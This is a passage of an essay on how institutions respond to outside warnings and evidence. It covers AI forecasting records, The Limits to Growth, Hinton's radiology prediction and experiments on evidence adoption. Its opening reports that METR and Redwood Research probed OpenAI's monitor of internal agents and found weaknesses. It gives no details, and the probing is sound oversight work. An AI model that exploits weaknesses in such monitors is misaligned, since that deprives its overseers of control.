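A less demanding request had a quicker effect at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks searching the system that monitors the company's internal agents for weaknesses and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live system, although METR has not verified this. Fixing a monitor does not slow down the company's research, and OpenAI already wanted the monitor to work.

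### Twelve minutes or 27 hours?

Outsiders without access can still use what the companies publish. The day after METR's November update, the writer and investor Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that charts of time horizons badly mislead people about real work. He compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI does research tasks inside the companies.

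Naam used an extrapolation that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, rather than METR's direct measurements, which are unreliable for the newest models. For the most capable AI on 1 September, it gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared each company's figure with the extrapolation for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

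In an addendum, Naam answered the objections that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The last seems important. OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On the invented curve described earlier, an agent that does this well on three-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take roughly 40 minutes. OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent only on 12-minute tasks. Their success rate rises slowly as tasks get shorter, which suggests that many failures have little to do with length. A request may be unclear, depend on something only the researcher knows, or have no solution. Such failures lower the 80 per cent horizon far more than the 50 per cent one.

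The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled from 23 per cent in March, which is not slow. Researchers probably give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

Naam's main point is still right. A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that AI can do 27 hours of a researcher's work, and METR had warned in its own guide against a similar reading of an eight-hour horizon. But Naam's figures don't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns the speed of progress on well-specified tasks, not the level reached on messy ones. Comparing the two would require the data that Anthropic redacted. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and asked Anthropic to publish the kind of figures that OpenAI had published.

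### What an outsider gives up

Access let METR learn that progress was continuing in models the public had never used. METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public estimates and report that they differed, which nobody working from published documents could have done. Anthropic's staff, who knew the data, could correct METR's mistakes before it published.

In return, METR gave up the ability to prove its case. Markopolos based his warning about Madoff on the number of options traded on a public exchange, which anyone who doubted him could look up. METR's evaluators wrote that readers have to trust their judgement "much more than would be ideal". An error in the redacted evidence, or one in Anthropic's favour, could go unnoticed for years.

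Access also depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable before METR had reached any conclusion. METR's willingness to criticise redactions might also affect whether companies give it access again. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all this, and its refusal of payment gives it some of the independence that Blackett's university post gave him, but it would lose access to the data if it walked out.

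Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the evidence instead of relying on its goodwill. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed this, and Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all, supported her proposal. Members of Congress could then read what METR read, but other researchers could not check it unless Congress published the evidence.

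## How often are the outsiders wrong?

Most of the outsiders in the earlier cases were right about something important, but they are a poor guide to outsiders in general because historians and journalists pick such cases after learning how they ended. Semmelweis and Markopolos became famous because doctors' hands did spread childbed fever and Madoff was a fraud. An equally detailed file sent to the SEC about an honest fund would not have become famous. Collections of such cases leave out the warnings that institutions were right to ignore, so they cannot show the base rate, which is the share of all warnings of a given kind that turn out to be right.

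A good warning can also be counted as a false alarm, because an institution that acts on it in time prevents the disaster. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people remember this as a panic over nothing. The programmers credit the repairs, while sceptics point out that Italy and other countries that had prepared much less also had few failures.

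Counting the outsiders' errors is even harder when a warning is partly right. Bloch, for example, foresaw trench warfare but expected Russia to hold out best.

### What a good reviewer lets through

Suppose an institution receives 1,000 warnings and 2 per cent of them are true. Its reviewer is good at the job, and passes 80 per cent of the true warnings to the managers but only 10 per cent of the false ones. The managers then receive 16 true warnings and 98 false ones, so only 14 per cent of the warnings they see are true. That is seven times the rate among all the warnings received, but the managers may still decide that the reviewer is useless, because about six out of seven of those they see are false. The reviewer has also dismissed four true warnings, and any of those could end up in a book about outsiders who were right but ignored.

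The 2 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for most institutions. A stricter reviewer would accept fewer wrong warnings but also reject more correct ones, and a more lenient reviewer would do the reverse.

| Who decides | True warnings passed (of 20) | False warnings passed (of 980) | Share of passed warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 16 | 98 | 14% |
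| A lenient reviewer, who passes 95% of true warnings and 40% of false ones | 19 | 392 | 5% |
| Two reviewers like the first, one after the other | 13 | 10 | 57% |

The lenient reviewer catches three more true warnings but also accepts 294 more false ones, or 98 for each extra true one. That is worthwhile only if missing a true warning is more than 98 times as bad as following up a false one.

If acting costs C, and acting on a true warning prevents a loss of L, then acting is worthwhile on average when the chance that the warning is true exceeds C/L. At 14 per cent, the loss has to be at least seven times the cost. For the SEC, a letter asking an independent party to confirm Madoff's trades would have cost almost nothing, and his clients had paid in some $18 billion, so even a tip with one chance in 10,000 of being right would have justified the letter. Closing his firm on a 14 per cent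 chance would have been indefensible, because closing firms on those odds would ruin about six honest ones for every fraud it stopped. A sensible institution therefore requires a much higher probability for drastic action than for checking a warning.

Two successive reviews of a warning work far better than one, but only if the second reviewer judges independently. When the SEC's New York staff investigated Madoff, they began by asking the colleagues who had just examined him and found nothing.

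### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is probably the best-known quantitative warning that a profession rejected. The Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems, commissioned it from Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity.

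Economists, to whom the modellers were outsiders, objected at once. Robert Solow argued that World3 had no prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it and look for substitutes. Nordhaus (1973) titled his critique "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data".

Two decades later, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, put the dispute in terms of an economist's formula for output:

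Y = H × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

Here Y is output, H the level of technology, L labour, R the flow of natural resources, T land and K capital. Each exponent is roughly that input's share of income. Suppose that population and labour grow by 2 per cent a year, land is fixed, resource use shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year and capital grows as fast as output. Output per person keeps rising as long as technology adds more than 0.45 per cent a year to output. Of that, 0.4 points offset the growing population and only 0.05 points offset the shrinking resources. Technology in rich countries had usually improved at least twice as fast as the 0.45 per cent needed.

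The formula's weak point is its fixed exponents, which assume that people can always replace resources with labour or capital on the same terms. If replacement is harder, the exponent of the scarcest input rises towards one, and eventually that input limits total output. The two sides disagreed about how easily people can do without resources that run out, and neither the formula nor World3 could settle this.

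In the standard scenario of the modellers' 1992 update, food per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40 per cent over the next three decades, and industrial output per person peaked around 2010. In reality, both have kept rising. The modellers also proposed that the world settle for industrial output of $350 per person a year, which they thought could give everyone the comforts of Europe. Nordhaus pointed out that average output in rich countries was about 58 times as much. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, which still left an elevenfold gap.

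Critics exaggerated too. A 1972 review claimed that *The Limits to Growth* had predicted that resources would run out by 1990, and a UN agency repeated this as late as 2002. According to *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), every turning point in the books' graphs comes after 2000, although that is hard to reconcile with the date Nordhaus gave for food.

In 2008, 2012 and 2014, Graham Turner compared the scenarios with what had happened and found that the world was following the standard scenario, in which resources run short and society collapses. Herrington used ten variables and a newer version of World3, and found that two other scenarios fitted best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse from pollution. The other assumes exceptionally fast technological progress and ends in a decline without collapse. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) suggests that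 slightly different methods may explain part of the disagreement with Turner.

These tests are weak support for the warning. Herrington allowed the model to be 20 per cent out on a variable's level and 50 per cent out on its rate of change. The four scenarios also diverge widely only after 2020, so a good fit up to then doesn't show whether collapse or a comfortable future is more likely. So far the economists have been right about resources, but they were less sure about pollution. Nordhaus wrote in 1992 that past cries of wolf did "not mean that the woods are safe", and he later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change.

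### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals ignored Hinton, and demand for radiologists grew. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016 and also used AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

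Hinton knew far more about image recognition than his audience, and software now matches specialists on some kinds of scan. But he was an outsider to hospitals, where radiologists also decide which scans to do, advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the result. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so if programmes had taken his advice and closed in 2017, the country would have had about 1,000 fewer new radiologists a year from around 2022.

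AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, lists Hinton's as a miss. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts. Only one of the five had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is again a selected sample, since bold claims attract attention. The grading also treats a forecast that comes true three months late the same as one that never does.

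### How far off were the AI forecasts?

The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

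| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most panel members | An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous unsolved maths problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
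| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Insiders made the biggest error in the table. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered the December 2024 survey, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late. The survey question gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. These are famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert still gave only a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help to solve one by 2040. Todd himself had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

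Researchers' long-range forecasts had been unstable for some time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

Todd traced his own misses to two mistakes. He assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly fall back to its old rate. He also assumed that test scores rise by a steady number of points, when early progress is closer to steady doubling, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20. His median forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may instead be too high. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by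 now, and Todd thinks they were right.

People who worry about AI did fairly well on short-range questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10 per cent. They expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7. They overestimated its score on a programming test (88 per cent against an actual 81) and underestimated its score on a hacking test (62 against 82). They expected three leading companies to earn $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was about $30 billion, though the survey had given them an outdated starting point. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share.

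Ajeya Cotra came third in that contest, but soon afterwards she badly underestimated progress. In January she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 60 per cent chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. The trend had pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she had added a margin in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, she wrote that over 100 hours was more likely, because a model had completed 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's set at least once. She suspected that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to test the new guess.

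### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is unusually easy to score because it attached numbers to dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the pace was about a third.

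In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while company valuations and the speed-up that AI gave to research were behind. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent. By August the pace was between 70 and 90 per cent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They had dropped some old predictions from the count, so this range is not strictly comparable with the February figures. The scenario had AI take over all coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, that would take 28 months and happen in mid-2027.

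Some of its political forecasts did worse. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. The forecasters called their prediction about public concern over AI their biggest error because the survey they had chosen showed no increase, although they suspected it was a poor measure.

In November the error changed direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a point the scenario had not reached until five months later. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. The result depends on METR's estimates, and at the low end of METR's range AI would be making progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

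In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI to take over coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he moved it to November 2027. Revising a forecast is good practice, but it makes it hard to say which version to credit. Lifland and his colleagues also graded their own work, although they published the individual results.

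### Did being outside the field help?

A 2022 tournament with 169 participants gives the cleanest comparison, because superforecasters, who were mostly outsiders, answered the same questions as specialists, who were mostly insiders. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers' report, covers the first 38 questions to be settled.

Outsiders did worse than specialists at forecasting progress in AI. Four of the questions concerned tests that AI systems later passed sooner or with higher scores than expected. Superforecasters, the outsiders, had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For the Olympiad gold medal in 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

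Superforecasters came closer than specialists on two questions about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while specialists expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The likely explanation is that superforecasters predict less change, which helps when a technology is stuck and hurts when it is moving fast. The typical member of either group did not beat a rule that simply continued the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Four related questions about AI are thin evidence about outsiders in general. However, an earlier analysis of another forecasting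 tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, while overestimating computing power.

### Crying wolf about AI

These scores measure how fast AI improves, while most warnings about AI concern the harm it might do. Critics say that the people who give those warnings have raised false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose said at a New York Times conference in late 2024 that people had begun to discount predictions of doom because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. The investor Sarah Guo added that people had said similar things about trains and electricity.

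The comparison with trains is weak. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, but nobody with relevant expertise made a serious case that railways would end humanity. Roose's argument is better, but its strength depends on what the warners claimed. Suppose an official initially thinks it equally likely that AI is harmless or that each new generation of models carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, as a warner claims. After ten generations without a catastrophe, the official should still put the chance that the warner is right at about 47 per cent. If the warner had claimed a 50 per cent chance each time, that figure should have fallen to about 0.1 per cent. Quiet years are therefore strong evidence against confident predictions of imminent disaster, but weak evidence against warnings about small or distant risks.

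Most prominent warnings have been of the second kind, and critics rarely cite a dated prediction of catastrophe that failed. Hinton, for instance, said in 2023 that machines smarter than people could arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast a false alarm before 2043. Calls for regulation are not predictions either, since it can be sensible to guard against something unlikely.

The critics still have a point about credibility. If a warning can't be refuted for 20 years, an institution can't tell from it whether the warner is careful or careless, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates. Some proposals also set their thresholds far too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, suggested strict controls for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations, on the grounds that they could pose an existential risk. GPT-3 was trained with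 three times as many in 2020. Such proposals give people some reason to discount later ones.

A warner's record of predicting AI progress gives officials little help in judging a warning of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The best short-range forecasters included both worried and unworried people.

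## What do experiments show about when institutions adopt outside evidence?

Well-known cases cannot show how often institutions act on outside evidence. Researchers can estimate this better by choosing a group of people, papers or proposals in advance and following all of them. In the strongest designs, they also randomly choose who receives the evidence, so any later difference between the groups reflects either the evidence or chance. Most of these studies concern useful findings, such as a more effective tax letter, and only a few concern evidence that a practice does harm.

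### Scientists who change field

In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues used about 26 million papers published since 1970 to study what happens when scientists move away from their earlier work. They measured each move by comparing the journals a paper cited with those its authors had cited in the previous three years. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 per cent ranked in the top 5 per cent by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. The gap has widened over five decades, and it also appeared when COVID-19 drew scientists from many fields to one subject.

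Citations measure how other scientists received a paper, so the gap could mean that newcomers do worse work or that specialists overlook their work. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version thought that the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences might also explain part of the gap (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025).

*Become a better you* (2021) reports nearly the opposite pattern. It compares scientists' later papers with their own early ones, and those who changed direction most also improved their citations most. Both results could be true. Scientists whose early papers attracted little notice have more reason to change direction and more room to improve, and the comparison leaves out those who changed direction and then gave up, because they have no later papers.

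*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that admissions committees penalised doctoral applicants who were changing discipline, even though these applicants had no scientific reputation to lose yet. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline reduced the penalty by about three-quarters. Such a referee acts much like a sponsor, although applicants who can get such a letter may also be better prepared. The committees were not necessarily prejudiced. If they had held newcomers to an unfairly high standard, the newcomers they admitted should have done better than other students, but they were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

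### After a star dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea on 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used software that groups papers by topic to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had worked, then compared those subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had not died.

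The number of papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. The number by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 per cent. By the fifth year this rise had offset the fall. For papers that ended up among the most-cited 1 per cent in all of biomedicine, the rise was about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. The new leaders came mostly from other fields, not from the dead scientists' rivals within the subfield.

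Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge an eminent person, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. After a star's death, fewer newcomers entered subfields where the star's close collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication.

This was not a randomized experiment, but the pattern also held for sudden deaths, which the scientists could not have prepared for. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields such as pure mathematics or particle physics, where teams are much smaller or much larger. Their newcomers were also qualified scientists, so a banker with figures on rifle fire might have fared differently. Still, the study captures the effect of outsiders deciding not to challenge the experts, which histories of ignored warnings cannot do because those outsiders leave no letters in the files.

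### Scoring an unfamiliar idea

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) used a grant competition at a leading research university to test how experts judge proposals from outside their own specialism. The researchers assigned reviewers to proposals at random and collected 2,130 scores. They measured how far each proposal lay from the reviewer's own work, and they assessed its novelty by checking whether pairs of its technical keywords had appeared together in earlier papers.

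Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the faults. Outsiders may therefore benefit from working outside the reviewer's expertise, provided their idea is not too novel.

We can't tell from the competition whether the reviewers were wrong, because nobody knows which of the rejected ideas would have worked. Novelty is also not always penalized. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics were more likely to be accepted if they had more unusual combinations of references. A journal that wants attention has a reason to publish surprising work, while a grant reviewer has to guess whether the proposed work can be done at all.

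### Letters that cities already sent

The best evidence on whether organisations change their routines in response to outside evidence comes from American city governments. Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British-founded group that applies psychology to public services, helped cities test changes to their letters and e-mails. One trial compared the usual demand for an unpaid traffic fine with a simpler version. City staff helped to design the trials, and the team gave them the results in a short, non-technical report.

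In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) later contacted every department involved in 73 trials across 30 cities and learned what had happened after each trial. The cities went on to use a tested version in 20 cases, or 27 per cent.

| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| City already sent the letter / letter was new | 67% / 12% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
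| Statistically significant improvement / no improvement | 30% / 25% |
| City's contact person still in the department / gone | 33% / 19% |
| Larger cities / smaller cities | 32% / 22% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. How well a letter had worked mattered surprisingly little to whether cities kept it. They dropped almost all the new messages, including two that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers asked 118 people to predict the results, many of them academics or staff of similar units. On average, they expected a gap of 11 points between existing and new letters, but the actual gap was 55.

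DellaVigna and colleagues blame inertia. A city that already sends a letter every year has someone whose job is to send it, so changing the wording is easy. If the trial created the letter, nobody has that job once the trial ends. As this explanation predicts, cities that didn't adopt a message created for a trial had stopped sending anything at all. Postage doesn't explain the gap in adoption between existing and new messages, which was just as large for messages sent online. Staff hadn't forgotten the results either, since 14 of the 15 who recalled a trial's results recalled them correctly.

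Evidence had more influence on cities' decisions when they were already sending the letter being tested. In those cases, they adopted about 90 per cent of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 45 per cent of the rest, though there were only 21 such trials. Across all 73 trials, the cities obtained about a third of the improvement they could have had.

Officials who had not adopted a successful message, and others who had taken no part, then rated what would have helped. They rated priority from decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One wrote that if evaluation is not part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list". They may prefer to blame their bosses, but their answers match what the cities did.

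The researchers did not randomly assign which letters were new, so departments that already sent letters may differ in other ways. Comparing trials within the same city left the gap unchanged, which makes it less likely that such differences explain it. A larger limit is that these cities had invited the scientists and volunteered for cheap, uncontroversial changes, while most outsiders with a warning are uninvited.

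### An invitation for 881 mayors

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues brought evidence to politicians who had not asked for it. At a convention for newly elected mayors in Brazil in late 2016, they randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter described several trials in which such letters had increased payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, callers asked the municipalities whether they sent reminders, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

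About 32 per cent of the municipalities in the comparison group adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, but the estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the share by about 4 points.

The mayors may not have acted because of the research findings. They might have acted after merely learning that such letters existed, or on a recommendation without figures. Their national association had organised the session with the researchers, which gave it a credibility that a stranger's e-mail would lack. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that the session did more to improve letters that towns already sent than to get towns to start sending them, though another model fitted the data about as well.

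In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials to estimate the effect of an early-childhood programme, then showed them real studies. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a study's results. On average they moved their estimates towards the results, but about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. By the standard rules of probability, a study with 10.9 times as many participants deserves 10.9 times as much weight relative to a person's earlier belief, but these officials gave it 1.8 times as much. An outsider may therefore gain little influence by enlarging a data set.

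### Experts against a formula

Outside numbers sometimes reach professionals as a formula that does part of their job. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. Such a rule might predict whether a prisoner will reoffend by adding points for age and previous convictions. The expert has similar information, and often an interview, but combines it by judgement.

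William Grove, David Zald and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), covering medical diagnoses, psychological assessments and other predictions about people. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The two performed about equally in the rest. Experience did not close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interview material to consider. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar advantage for formulas, about 13 per cent, in a 2006 analysis of counselling and clinical psychology.

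A formula has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts. Its weights also come from recorded outcomes, while many experts never learn how their predictions turned out. Meehl himself gave the best argument for overriding a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But experts make too many exceptions for cases that turn out to be ordinary, and they lose more accuracy on these than they gain on the real exceptions.

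Half a century of such comparisons changed clinical practice much less than their consistent results would suggest. This fits Porter's argument that professions accept rules of calculation mainly when they are too weak to refuse them. Many of the formulas were also awkward to use, and an average gain of 10 per cent may look small to a doctor treating one patient.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found another reason in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked volunteers to make predictions, such as how well business students would do, and let them stake a bonus on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Volunteers who had first seen how the model's forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They seemed to forgive people's mistakes more readily than the model's.

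The volunteers were not professionals defending their own trade, and later work has narrowed the finding. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people chose an imperfect model much more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore showed in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters in national security gave little weight to the advice whatever its source, and were less accurate as a result.

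In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, an AI system predicted findings on chest X-rays more accurately than almost two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

### When the evidence is bad news

Institutions would usually prefer a warning to be false, whereas the American cities had no reason to resent a simpler tax letter. The cities' lawyers and communications staff had also already given their input, yet the cities kept only about a quarter of the changes they tested. Outsiders whose figures imply blame should expect a lower adoption rate. A warning of danger could be an exception if it attracts the attention of senior people, which the city officials said they lacked.

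Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people discount bad news. They recruited 400 officials, aid staff and researchers, mostly at workshops or at the headquarters of two development banks. Each participant estimated how much an imaginary programme would raise school enrolment, then saw new results that were randomly chosen to be better or worse than that estimate.

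A person's new belief can be written as

new belief = old belief + k × (result − old belief)

where k is the weight given to the result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 points and k is 0.5. A result of 5 moves the estimate to 4, and a result of 1 moves it to 2. An official who uses 0.6 for good news and 0.4 for bad ends at 4.2 or 2.2, and so becomes too hopeful on average even if the evidence is evenly balanced.

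Vivalt and Coville found a bias in this direction, and that participants paid too little attention to the uncertainty in the results. Together the two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than they should, with a range of uncertainty 31 per cent too narrow. Researchers were no less biased than officials.

Other experiments found little or no bias against bad news. The Brazilian officials gave bad news about as much weight as good news. Barron's *Belief Updating* found no difference in a laboratory experiment on purely financial questions, although earlier studies had found one when the news concerned people's opinions of themselves. If the bias depends on whether the news is personal, it should be stronger for warnings that blame their readers than for most of the findings in these experiments.

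People's existing beliefs also affect how they respond to evidence. An abstract quoted in The Living Library's *how people update beliefs about climate change good news and bad news* describes an experiment with forecasts of global warming. People firmly convinced of man-made climate change revised their beliefs far more after unexpectedly bad forecasts than after good ones, and the least convinced did the reverse. An alarming forecast could therefore widen the gap between the two groups' beliefs.

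These experiments record beliefs, mostly within minutes. Intensive care offers a rare comparison of what institutions did after evidence for and against the same practice. In 2001 a Belgian trial suggested that keeping very ill patients' blood sugar strictly within a low range saved lives. In 2009 a larger international trial of about 6,100 patients found that 27.5 per cent died under strict control, compared with 24.9 per cent under the usual care. Daniel Niven, Gordon Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015) followed 113 American intensive care units over the period of both trials' publication. The units slowly adopted strict control after the first trial and barely reduced their use of it after the second.

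The evidence in both cases came from doctors and appeared in leading medical journals, so the units could not dismiss it as the work of outsiders. Following the second trial meant stopping a practice the units had built into their routines, so inertia worked against ending an old practice, whereas in the American cities it worked against adopting a new one.

Evidence of harm can also change practice quickly. In 2002 a large American trial reported that a common hormone treatment for women after the menopause raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke. Prescriptions fell by more than a third within about a year. The results were on the front pages, and women who read them could stop taking the pills themselves, which patients in intensive care could not do with their treatment.
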